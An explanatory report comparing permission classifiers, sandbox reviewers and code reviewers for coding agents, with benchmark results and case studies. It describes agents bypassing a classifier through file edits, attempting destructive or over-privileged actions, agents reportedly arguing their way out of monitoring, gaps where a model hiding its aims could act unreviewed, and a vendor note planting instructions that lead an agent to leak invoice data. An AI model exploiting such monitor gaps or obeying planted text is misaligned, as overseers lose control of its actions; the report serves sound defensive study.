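*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the first independent evaluation of auto mode. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich built a benchmark, AmPermBench, from 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. The aim of each request is clear, but the wording often leaves the exact targets or limits open. One version gives the full name of the job to cancel, another mentions only that "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention", and others cover a whole range of tickets. The test environment places items the agent may change next to similar ones it must leave alone.

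An answer key lists which items are which. Another model compared each of the agent's actions with the key, and a person who checked 50 of these judgments agreed with 44. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something:

| | Off-limits actions allowed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Calls the classifier judged** | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| **File edits that skipped it** | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
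| **All actions** | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

The agent sometimes couldn't find the command it expected, so it directly edited the entries in the project file that recorded the jobs or stored objects. Of the 51 harmful edits, 49 came from clearing out stored files. As Ji and colleagues point out, the agent wasn't trying to get around the check. It used the tool it had, and auto mode approves edits inside the project without running the classifier.

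The gap is real, but the benchmark probably exaggerates how often it matters. The test counts deleting an entry from `objects.json` as deleting the stored object, but in most real systems that edit would leave the object in place. Many teams describe their servers in project files, but edits to those files usually take effect only when someone runs a command to apply them, and the classifier would check that command. The risk is greater in projects where another program acts on a file as soon as it changes, because nobody can review the edit before it does harm.

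Even without the file edits, the 70% miss rate is four times Anthropic's 17%. Ji and colleagues say the figures aren't directly comparable, because theirs come from a stress test built around unclear permission. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work, and a person had already recognized that something was wrong in each case. The false alarm rates differ even more, at 32% in the stress test and 0.4% in Anthropic's data, because most everyday commands are well within what the user allowed.

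The errors suggest that the classifier responded partly to how dangerous an action looked, and not only to whether the user had authorized that particular target. When a request concerned a production system or another high-impact target, misses across all actions fell from 88% to 75%, but false alarms rose from 9% to 35%. Auto mode raised the share of tasks that the agent completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

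### Rules that nobody stated

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, later found a more basic reason for the high miss rate. They ran AmPermBench on newer versions of three coding agents, including Claude Code with Sonnet 5 as its classifier. Claude Code blocked 11 of 24 off-limits actions (46%) and 19 of 52 permitted ones (37%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

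Yang and colleagues found that, of the 143 actions across the three agents that the answer key put off limits, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor any earlier tool result. For example, a user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only files that belong to that user, but the request doesn't mention ownership. A careful human reviewer with the same information could have made the same mistake. The benchmark's miss rate therefore depends heavily on how much the requests leave unspecified, as well as on how good the classifier is.

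To separate the two, Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request that stated the missing limits, then had the classifier judge the same actions again. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its false alarm rate from 42% to 2%. The 67% is higher than the original 13 out of 24 because the classifier's verdicts vary. It missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions over three rounds with the original requests, so small differences on this test mean little.

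The added sentences were complete and correct because they came from the answer key. Real users will forget to state some limits, so 8% is closer to a best case than a forecast. Stating the limits helped even more when the agent read them before it started. In 384 new runs with the added sentences, the three agents proposed no off-limits actions, and the share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in the right state rose from 25% to 94%.

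The same study bears on Anthropic's decision to hide tool results from the classifier. Yang and colleagues tested nine models using a checking procedure based on that of Qwen Code, another coding agent. With the original requests, showing the models tool results didn't help, as the miss rate was 58% without them and 62% with them. Once the requests stated the limits, the miss rate was 9% without tool results and 2% with them. The benefit was largest when a command identified a job only by its number and the owner's name appeared only in an earlier result. In those cases, tool results cut the miss rate from 60% to 4%. Hiding tool results therefore does little harm when the user's request is vague, but substantial harm when it is precise. Yang and colleagues didn't put hostile text into the tool results, so they didn't measure how well hiding them protects the classifier from such text.

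When Yang and colleagues replaced Sonnet 5 with a stronger classifier, Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of the 24 actions to one, but false blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134. Opus 5.5 had refused to answer any of the 197 second-stage requests it received, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict.

### Later changes and prevented incidents

Since March, Anthropic has given the classifier some of the facts it lacked without showing it the agent's tool results. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself runs `git status` and reports to the classifier whether there is any unsaved work. The classifier also checks whether a push would send code to a public, private or trusted destination, because the same command can be routine in one case and a leak in another. The user can no longer approve some actions in auto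 mode. To send secrets to an outside service, for instance, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Anthropic reports that the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it and Anthropic strengthened it. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so the models' own resistance to injection probably explains most of that result.

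Turning on Code Mode, a newer feature, changes the unit of oversight from a single tool call to a program. The agent writes a program that can make several tool calls, and the classifier judges it once, before it runs. The classifier doesn't check each call separately, so it has to predict from the code what the calls will do.

Anthropic describes three incidents that auto mode prevented inside the company. In one, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, during a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units a computing cluster uses to run programs. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control of the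 cloud account. After each block, Claude found a safer way or asked the user.

A check on single calls suits these cases because the danger was apparent from the command itself or from comparing it with the request. They show that the classifier can stop serious damage, but not how often it does, because Anthropic selected them. Anthropic makes a weaker, hypothetical claim about its 2026 cybersecurity tests, in which Claude models broke into real systems. Its assessment of those incidents argues that auto mode and Anthropic's other production safeguards would have added a layer of defense that the tests lacked.

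Some customers still don't rely on auto mode for their riskiest work. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who goes back to checking each tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Anthropic also recommends manual checks for high-stakes changes.

Reading the command is not always enough. *Shall We Approve?* describes two tasks in which auto mode allowed the exact command the user had requested. In one, a deployment tool also replaced the project's source code with a comment. In the other, a command to update a database also dropped three of its tables. The paper's own approver first ran each command in a sandbox and examined what changed, which added about half a second to each command it allowed. It blocked both commands, and the agent then completed the tasks safely another way.

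## Codex Auto-review: checking only what leaves the sandbox

Many of the actions that auto mode's classifier checks are test runs and small scripts that couldn't harm anything outside the project. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, avoids most of those checks by working in a sandbox, where it edits files and runs commands without review. When it needs something the sandbox forbids, it has to ask for approval, and a second agent can answer in place of the user.

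OpenAI released this second agent, called Auto-review, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents it as an alternative to two older settings. One asked a person about each action outside the sandbox, and the other, Full Access, removed the sandbox. The constant questions pushed people towards Full Access or rules with nearly the same effect. For example, a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that began with `python`.

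The unit of oversight is a request to cross the sandbox boundary. The check is still blocking and usually covers a single tool call. Whether a call needs the check depends mostly on what it tries to reach, and much less on which tool the agent used.

### What triggers a review

By default, Codex has no network access, and the operating system usually confines it to the current project's folder, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The feature's documentation, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, lists the requests that go to the reviewer:

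- shell commands that ask for permissions beyond the sandbox
- network requests that the sandbox or the organization's policy has blocked
- edits to files outside the folders where Codex may write
- calls to connected apps and services whose settings require approval
- visits to a new website in the agent's browser

Everything the sandbox permits runs without review, and users and administrators can change what it permits. OpenAI's own settings let Codex contact a list of expected sites, block others and require approval for unfamiliar ones. They also let some common commands run outside the sandbox without approval, such as viewing a pull request or reading a computing cluster's logs.

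All of this depends on a working sandbox. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen recalls that when Codex had no sandbox for Windows, users had to approve nearly every command, even reads, or give the agent full access. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes the current version, which enforces file and network limits on macOS, Linux and Windows.

### How the reviewer decides

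The reviewer reads the exact request and a shortened transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. It doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning. It can make read-only lookups but rarely does.

Anthropic made nearly the opposite choice when it removed the agent's prose and the tool results from its classifier's input. The Codex reviewer is more likely to have information about who owns a file or where a key came from. In tests by Yang and colleagues, such information reduced misses when the user had stated clear limits. But the reviewer also reads text that an attacker may have written. In its own adversarial testing, OpenAI found cases where Auto-review could be misled into approving commands.

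The reviewer's verdict depends on what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. It should block actions that would leak private data, search for credentials, seriously weaken security or permanently destroy something. It should also block untrusted code, and instructions from untrusted content that conflict with the user's. An explicit request from the user can justify a risky action. In April the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting, although Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models were better at recognizing both risk and the user's intent.

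OpenAI gives this job to a separate agent because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat the need for approval as another obstacle.

In the payment test, calls 1 to 6 would run without review under the default settings, including the one that read the passwords in `.env`. Call 7 would fail because the sandbox has no network access, so the live charges wouldn't go out. Codex would have to ask for network access, and the reviewer could see from the transcript which file the key came from. If something there marked the key as live, the reviewer might refuse. It might also approve, since the developer wanted a working test and the key would go only to the company that issued it. If the team had put the payment company on its list of allowed sites, call 7 would run without review too.

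When the reviewer denies a request, it gives Codex a reason. Codex must then find a substantially safer way or stop and ask the user. Its instructions forbid using a workaround to pursue the same result. After three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, the software interrupts the agent's current turn. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer also checks the retry and can refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

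### OpenAI's 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions | Share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Stayed inside the sandbox** | 9,280 | 92.8% |
| **Went to the reviewer** | 720 | 7.2% |
| Reviewer approved | 713 | 7.13% |
| Reviewer denied | 7 | 0.07% |
| Codex continued in a safer way after the denial | 4 | 0.04% |
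| Codex stopped and asked the user after the denial | 3 | 0.03% |

Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone, or about one in every 14 actions. With Auto-review, there were three interruptions, or one in every 3,333 actions. This 240-fold reduction is close to OpenAI's general claim of roughly 200-fold.

The sandbox also saves time, because 9,280 of the actions don't wait for a model to review them. OpenAI doesn't publish the delay per review, but the approver in *Shall We Approve?* took a median of 3.3 seconds. At that rate, 720 reviews would take about 40 minutes, while reviewing all 10,000 actions would take more than nine hours.

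However, the snapshot measures only convenience. It doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes, whether the seven denials were right, or how many of the 9,280 unreviewed actions did harm. OpenAI notes that the ratios depend on the work and on how the user sets up the sandbox. Letting Codex write to more folders and contact more sites would make the ratios look better because fewer requests would reach the reviewer, but nobody would check the actions that no longer needed approval. When too many routine actions need review, OpenAI recommends adding narrow exceptions. A rule that allows `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests, is much safer than one that allows every `python` command.

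### What the tests cover

To measure false alarms, Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer requests that users inside OpenAI had approved in March 2026. It approved 99.1% of them. If the users were always right, the false alarm rate was 0.9%, but some of the denials may have been correct, because people sometimes approve things they shouldn't. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how the reviewer handled requests that users had rejected, which would have been a useful test of recall on real work.

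Real traffic contains too few dangerous actions to measure recall well, so they relied heavily on synthetic cases:

| Test set | What it contains | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| **Overeager actions** | Unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| **Prompt injection, main categories** | Attacks that try to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data to an outside destination | 99.3% |
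| **Prompt injection, all categories** | The main categories plus others, including destructive deletions and data tampering | 90.2% |
| **MonitoringBench, hard version** | Whole trajectories, which count as caught if the reviewer would reject any action | 96.1% |

The 90.2% recall figure appears only in a footnote. With all categories included, the share of injection cases that the reviewer missed rises from 0.7% to 9.8%, so recall on the added categories must be well below 90%. If deletions and tampering were the only additions and all five categories were the same size, recall on those two would be about 77%.

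OpenAI says the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because they weren't serious enough, and that its researchers often agreed. That is plausible, since a reviewer that blocked every small deletion would be a nuisance. It also means the test set mixes serious harm with actions that perhaps should go ahead, so the 90.2% may understate how well the reviewer catches serious deletions. A separate score for serious deletions would show whether it does.

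The 96.1% for MonitoringBench isn't comparable with the other figures, because it counts whole trajectories and the reviewer gets several chances to catch each one.

Recall on reviewed requests is also higher than recall on all harmful actions. If 20 of 100 harmful actions happen inside the sandbox, a reviewer that catches 90.3% of the other 80 stops about 72 in total. OpenAI doesn't estimate what share of harmful actions stays inside the sandbox, and that share probably matters more than a few percentage points of recall on reviewed requests.

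### Harm the reviewer doesn't see

Inside its sandbox, Codex can overwrite a developer's unsaved work, delete a data file or put a bug in the payment code without making a request for Auto-review to judge. How much damage it can do this way depends on the size of the sandbox. OpenAI's published settings let Codex write anywhere in a developer's `~/development` folder, which may hold many projects, so an agent that misunderstood its task could damage a project it wasn't working on.

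A request can also look harmless at the boundary when the work behind it isn't. If Codex asks to upload finished code to the team's repository, the request is routine, but the code may contain a serious flaw that the agent wrote earlier inside the sandbox. The reviewer decides whether the upload should happen, and it would need to review the code properly to find the flaw.

For both reasons, Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not protect against a model that hides its aims. Such a model could make an innocent-looking request or act where nobody reviews it. OpenAI monitors for this separately, in several layers, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). But OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, warns that such monitoring may flag an action only after it has finished.

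OpenAI has since extended the system to persistent agents, using the sandbox and Auto-review together, according to its post on securing these agents. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that by October 2026 OpenAI required Auto-review for all internal use of Codex and had updated the reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. The documentation still refers readers to the April post for test results.

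### Which calls can safely skip review?

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex Auto-review both let most edits inside a project through, but they differ on commands:

| Action | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| **Edit a project file** | Runs unless the path is protected | Runs unless the path is protected |
| **Run a local test or script** | Classifier checks it unless a narrow rule allows it | Runs inside the sandbox |
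| **Edit a file elsewhere on the machine** | Classifier checks it | Reviewer checks it unless Codex may write to that folder |
| **Contact a website** | Classifier checks it | Reviewer checks it unless a policy already allows or bans the site |

Auto mode's classifier has to predict what a local script will do. Codex can simply run it, because the operating system applies the same limits whatever the script contains. Codex loses this advantage when the script needs the network, because its reviewer then has to judge the script too.

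Cursor, another coding tool, has a feature that is also called Auto-review and combines the two approaches. Most commands skip review because they run in a sandbox or are on a list of allowed commands. A small model judges the rest and can open project files, so it can read a script before deciding whether the agent may run it. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that the model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. The Codex reviewer denies about 1%, but this doesn't show that Cursor's is stricter, because the two products send different actions to review. Gomes and McPeak tested the model on 6,122 labeled examples from internal sessions and on synthetic dangerous cases, but they don't publish its recall. Cursor's Auto-review is the default for new users, while Codex still sends approval prompts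 to the user by default.

Isolation is a good reason to exempt an action from review if its main danger lies outside the sandbox. For example, a test that can't reach the payment company can't charge anyone. Isolation is a weaker reason when the sandbox contains something valuable, such as the passwords in `.env`. Exempting reads is then only as safe as the checks on what Codex later does with the passwords.

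Some of the damage an agent does inside the sandbox can be reversed. Version control can restore a file if someone committed it before the agent changed it, but it can't restore uncommitted work or a file such as `.env`, which developers usually keep out of version control because it contains passwords. The sandbox limits where Codex can write but doesn't save earlier versions of files. A team that wanted to rely on the exemption for actions inside the sandbox could take a snapshot of the whole folder before the agent starts.

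Later review can justify exempting an action if the action can't cause harm before that review. A bug in the function that splits a bill can't affect customers until someone merges and releases the code, so a reviewer still has time to find it. But if another program acts on a file immediately, and the file is in a folder where Codex may write, Codex has the same gap that Ji and colleagues found in auto mode.

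For ordinary code, the review can wait until the agent proposes its changes for merging. OpenAI says every pull request inside the company gets an automatic review. In that review, a model may catch some of what Auto-review doesn't check, as long as the evidence is in the code.

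## OpenAI's code reviewer: checking diffs, commits and pull requests

OpenAI's code reviewer automatically checks pull requests inside the company, looking for bugs in code that Codex or a person wants to merge. Its unit of oversight is a proposed change, which can be a diff, a single commit or a whole pull request. It is separate from Auto-review, which decides whether Codex may take an action. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) presents the code reviewer as a check on an agent's output, to be used alongside checks on its actions and reasoning.

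### Diffs, commits and pull requests

A diff can compare any two versions of the code, so it may cover one edit or a year of work. Reviewers usually read a pull request with several commits as one combined diff, which compares the code before the first commit with the code after the last.

The combined diff omits anything that one commit adds and a later one removes. Suppose the agent in the payment test included `.env` in its first commit by mistake and deleted it in the second. The file would not appear in the combined diff, but its passwords would still be in the project's history, where anyone with access to the repository could read them. A reviewer who checked each commit would find them, but would also raise false alarms about half-finished code that the next commit completes.

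There is little evidence on monitoring agents commit by commit. Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewer on recent commits from popular open-source projects to measure the quality of its comments, but they didn't compare commits with pull requests. In daily use, the reviewer mostly checks pull requests.

### How the reviewer tests a suspicion

The reviewer can start automatically when a GitHub pull request moves from draft to ready. Developers can also ask for a review in a comment, or run one on their own machine before they share the code. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), the reviewer compares the stated purpose of the pull request with the diff, follows the change into the rest of the codebase, and runs code and tests to check how the program behaves.

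The bill-splitting fix shows why the last two steps matter. A reviewer can tell from the diff that the function now divides 1,000 cents into 334, 333 and 333. But suppose another file handles refunds by calling the same function with a negative total. Python's whole-number division always rounds down, so −1,000 divided by three gives −334, and the function returns −332, −334 and −334. The total is correct, but the customer who paid $3.34 gets back only $3.32.

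A reviewer with the whole repository could find the refund code and run the function with −1,000 to check for a bug. With only the diff, it would have to guess whether anyone uses negative totals. It could either not comment and miss the bug, or comment and risk a false alarm.

### Why OpenAI accepts missed bugs

OpenAI tuned the reviewer for precision, which is the share of its comments that are correct, and accepted somewhat lower recall in return. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment roughly like this:

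```
value = P(correct) × cost saved
      − cost of checking the comment
      − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour of debugging, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and the trust lost to a false alarm is as bad as losing another 20 minutes. The comment is worth posting if it has a better than 37.5% chance of being right. If a correct comment would save only 15 minutes, the chance has to be above about 86%. A reviewer that follows this rule will leave out many suspected bugs, including some real ones. Trębacz and colleagues accepted missing some bugs because developers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy.

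The same formula sets a much lower threshold for severe bugs. If a flaw could cause 10,000 minutes of work, a comment is worth posting even when the probability that the flaw is real is only 0.3%. A setting that suits everyday bugs may produce too few comments about security flaws or sabotage. Teams can change the setting with written instructions for a project or part of it. During training, by contrast, OpenAI uses automated checks on a model's code to catch as many mistakes as possible, and false alarms matter less.

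It is also hard to measure how often a comment is wrong. OpenAI hired experienced engineers to grade the comments, but they were judging code they didn't maintain. In a talk, Trębacz (2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*) recalled writing code, dismissing the reviewer's comments on it, and finding after an hour's investigation that they were right. A developer with less time would have counted those comments as false alarms.

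### The diff alone or the whole repository

Most earlier automated reviewers read only the diff, perhaps with a few surrounding lines, which is the fastest method. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the diff, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Both were added together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Training the model specifically for review improved the results further.

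Other researchers have found that extra context doesn't always help. For *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,505 valid review comments on 200 pull requests and had engineers label what a reviewer needed to see to make each one. The changed lines were enough for 754 of the comments, so a reviewer who saw nothing else could in principle make half of them. Another 518 needed the rest of the file, and 233 needed other parts of the repository or the pull request's description.

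Zhang and colleagues then tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet both without extra context and as an agent that could search the repository. As an agent, its precision rose from 8.7% to 39.9%, but its recall fell from 42.9% to 10.1%. The agent made about a twentieth as many comments, so much of the difference may come from how readily each version commented rather than from access to the repository. GPT-5.2 gained less precision as an agent, from 7.0% to 9.9%, and its recall fell further, from 47.1% to 3.0%.

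In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) gave eight models a fixed package of information about each pull request. All eight did worse when the package grew from about 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) to 2,500, even though the additions described related code and tests. Kumar's models couldn't run anything or choose what to look up, so this doesn't contradict OpenAI's result. Repository access is probably most useful when the reviewer already has a question, such as whether refunds use the same function.

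### Newer results on known bugs

The most informative newer test is CRBugBench, from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* by Yang, He and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 1,000 pull requests that introduced a bug, taken from the history of 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs before merging, and people discovered the other half later. An AI reviewer received each pull request as it stood before the fix, along with the repository, and succeeded if one of its top five comments identified the bug.

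| Model | Recall, bugs people caught before merging | Recall, bugs people found later | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 | 9.8 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 | 4.5 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.62 | 3.7 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.22 | 5.1 minutes |

All four models ran in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, so these aren't scores for OpenAI's own reviewer. They do show how fast this kind of review is improving, with the best model's average recall rising from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026. But results were up to 25.5% worse on two large private codebases at one company. One reason is that only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects.

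Models with access to the repository did not always understand it. Across all the runs, they opened the file with the bug 95.6% of the time but identified the bug only 56.2% of the time. They spent most of their effort reading and searching, and only 8% of their turns running code. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both claimed that it worked. A false description can mislead a reviewer that compares a change with its stated purpose, especially when the same agent wrote both.

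CRBugBench also gives a rough idea of how many extra comments come with higher recall. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to be more comprehensive, its average recall rose from 57.3% to 62.7%, and its comments per pull request increased from about 3.1 to 4.6. That is around 150 extra comments per 100 pull requests to catch about five more of the known bugs. Some of the extra comments may have identified other real problems, but the benchmark doesn't grade them, so it can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate. The extra model use was negligible, and the main burden is the time developers spend reading the comments.

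People and models also found different bugs. Human reviewers had caught 500 of the 1,000, and Claude Opus 5 caught 321 of those they had missed, so together they would have caught 82.1%. The 50% human rate results from how the researchers chose the bugs, so it isn't a general measure of human skill. People were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, while the models were better at finding severe bugs.

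### What developers do with the comments

Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests that Codex had written entirely in the cloud, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, and over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive.

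These figures show that the comments are often useful, but they don't measure recall, because nobody can react to a comment that the reviewer didn't make. An author might ignore a comment because it is wrong or too minor, or because the fix can wait. The gap between 46% and 53% is also ambiguous, since the reviewer may be less accurate on Codex's code or people may care less about improving code they didn't write.

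A separate experiment gives some reason to doubt the reviewer when it checks Codex's own code. Trębacz and colleagues tested it on bugs that code authors had already confirmed, and limited how much reasoning it could do. With less reasoning, its recall fell faster on Codex's code than on code written by people. Codex writes and reviews code with the same underlying model, so it could overlook the same mistake twice. It could also come to write code that its own reviewer tends to pass. OpenAI says it has no clean way to measure this, but it took the rate at which authors act on comments as a sign that the reviewer was still effective.

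Anthropic released a similar product in March 2026, in which several agents search for bugs in parallel and then try to rule out false alarms. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's internal pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25, several times as much as the reviews in CRBugBench. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but this excludes bad comments they ignored, so the figure doesn't show that Anthropic's reviewer is much more accurate than OpenAI's.

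Neither company recommends replacing human reviewers with its product. OpenAI calls its product an additional reviewer, and the findings from Anthropic's reviewer neither approve nor block a pull request, according to Anthropic's documentation, *Code Review*. But Trębacz reported that some developers had started to treat a clean review as proof that code was safe to deploy. That is a mistake, because even the best model in CRBugBench missed more than a quarter of the known bugs.

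### What can wait for the merge

The end of the task is a good time to check code. The change is complete, so a reviewer can judge a new function together with the code that calls it. The reviewer can test the change in a separate copy of the project, and the team can reject it or later revert it. The agent's commands also don't have to wait for a verdict. Reviewing 200 tool calls at ten minutes each would take 33 hours, but a single ten-minute review adds little delay to a pull request that is already waiting for a colleague. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), which describes the automated reviewer at the internet company Cloudflare, reports that the median wait for a first review in the company's projects was often hours.

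These advantages don't extend to actions the agent takes while producing the diff, such as the live charges in the payment test, because the diff doesn't show them. If the agent uploads customer data while looking for a bug, or changes a setting on a live server, rejecting the pull request doesn't retrieve the data or restore the setting.

Running the tests can occasionally give the reviewer a clue. According to the message on the payment fix, the test passes. If a reviewer ran it in a clean copy of the project without `.env`, it would fail because it had no key, and the reviewer could ask how the agent had got it to pass. This works only because the test still needs the key. If the agent had uploaded something unnecessarily, the reviewer would have nothing to reproduce.

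### Splitting and bundling changes

An agent can propose the same work as one large pull request or several small ones, and this affects what a reviewer notices. If the agent bundles the payment fix with a library update and 600 lines of reformatting, the reviewer can easily miss the few lines that matter. Splitting a new refund feature into five pull requests makes each one easier to read, but the effects of changes can combine, just as those of tool calls can. A reviewer might approve a function in the first pull request that becomes dangerous only when the fourth makes it available on the public website.

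Yang and colleagues estimated how recall varied with the size of a change, adjusting for other differences such as the bug's type and severity. An increase of one standard deviation in size (on a logarithmic scale) multiplied the odds of catching the bug by 0.59. A reviewer that normally catches 72% of bugs would then catch about 60%. Recall was also lower when a pull request mixed different kinds of files, such as code, tests and settings. The odds of catching a bug were about half as high in bug fixes as in new features, perhaps because the models mainly checked whether the fix worked rather than what else it might break.

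These associations come from comparing different pull requests. Yang and colleagues didn't split the same change in several ways and review each version, which would better test whether splitting helps. Their results agree with the older research they summarize on human reviewers, who reviewed larger changes less effectively, made fewer useful comments on them, and found changes that mixed several concerns harder to review. That research predates coding agents and automated reviewers of this quality, but automated reviewers seem to have the same problem.

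Anthropic's figures are less clear. Its reviewer finds something in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. Large changes have more room for bugs, so this doesn't mean it reviews them better. Large changes average 7.5 findings and small ones 0.5, or fewer than 7.5 findings per 1,000 changed lines in large changes and more than ten in small ones. The reviewer may be missing more in large changes, or large changes may contain more routine code.

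Small changes can be dangerous. Anthropic describes a one-line edit to a live service that looked routine but would have broken its login system. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it. A team that exempted all small pull requests from review would have merged it.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

A human attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems use, shows how evidence can be spread across units. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years, became a maintainer, and released a version with a backdoor in February 2024. Andres Freund disclosed it publicly on March 29. The malicious files in the project's repository accounted for only eight commits, according to Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), a statement from the project's original maintainer. The maintainer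 later rechecked the history and judged most of Jia Tan's other commits to be fine. According to Tukaani's notes on that review, some commits make sense only as a series, including one set that was simplest to review as a whole.

The project's longer history contained other evidence that no review of a diff would have revealed. In 2022, several apparently fake accounts had pressed the maintainer to share control. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) found the attacker's behavior hard to distinguish from an enthusiastic contributor's, so even the full history might not have been enough at the time. A perfect review of every commit would have missed the code that activated the backdoor, because it was only in the release files that users downloaded and never in the repository. Finding it required comparing the release with the reviewed code, which would also be sensible wherever a coding agent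 can build or publish a release.

### Twice as many pull requests

Coding agents also increase the amount of code that needs review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. They analyzed 196,212 pull requests from a panel of 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, which met the company's target. The median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 changed lines, so the increase didn't come just from splitting work into smaller pieces.

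Human review didn't keep up. The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

How often people review pull requests varies in other projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source repositories from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for those with signs of it was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. For contributors who operate fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%. In another open-source sample, *On Autopilot?*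 (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI were closed without an explicit review. If a project doesn't require review before merging, a pull request gives people a chance to check the code but doesn't ensure that anyone does.

Despite the drop in human review, He and colleagues found that reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of pull requests. A sharp increase would have been a warning that more bad code was getting through. However, in their model of individual developers, heavy AI use was associated with about 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts, so the team still has more reverts to deal with even though they make up a smaller share.

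Reverts count only problems that someone noticed, traced to a particular change and chose to undo. Developers often repair a bug with a new change instead, especially if later work depends on the faulty one. The researchers therefore also looked at bug fixes, which grew about 2.6 times per developer in the same model. They couldn't tell whether these fixed old bugs or new ones. Developers opened more fixes in the week after merging AI-written code, but they also opened more new features, and the difference between the two increases was negligible.

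The study is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that automated review catches what human reviewers used to. A count of reverts misses undiscovered security flaws, code that slowly becomes harder to maintain and anything an agent did outside the repository. Less careful review could also reduce reverts for a while, if fewer people notice what is wrong. The XZ Utils backdoor was disclosed nearly five weeks after the first compromised release, and counting reverts during that time would have given no warning of it.

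## How permitted steps add up to a violation

Most of the XZ Utils attacker's commits were harmless when judged alone, and an agent's tool calls can likewise be harmless individually but harmful together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note with planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks to send the file to the auditor.

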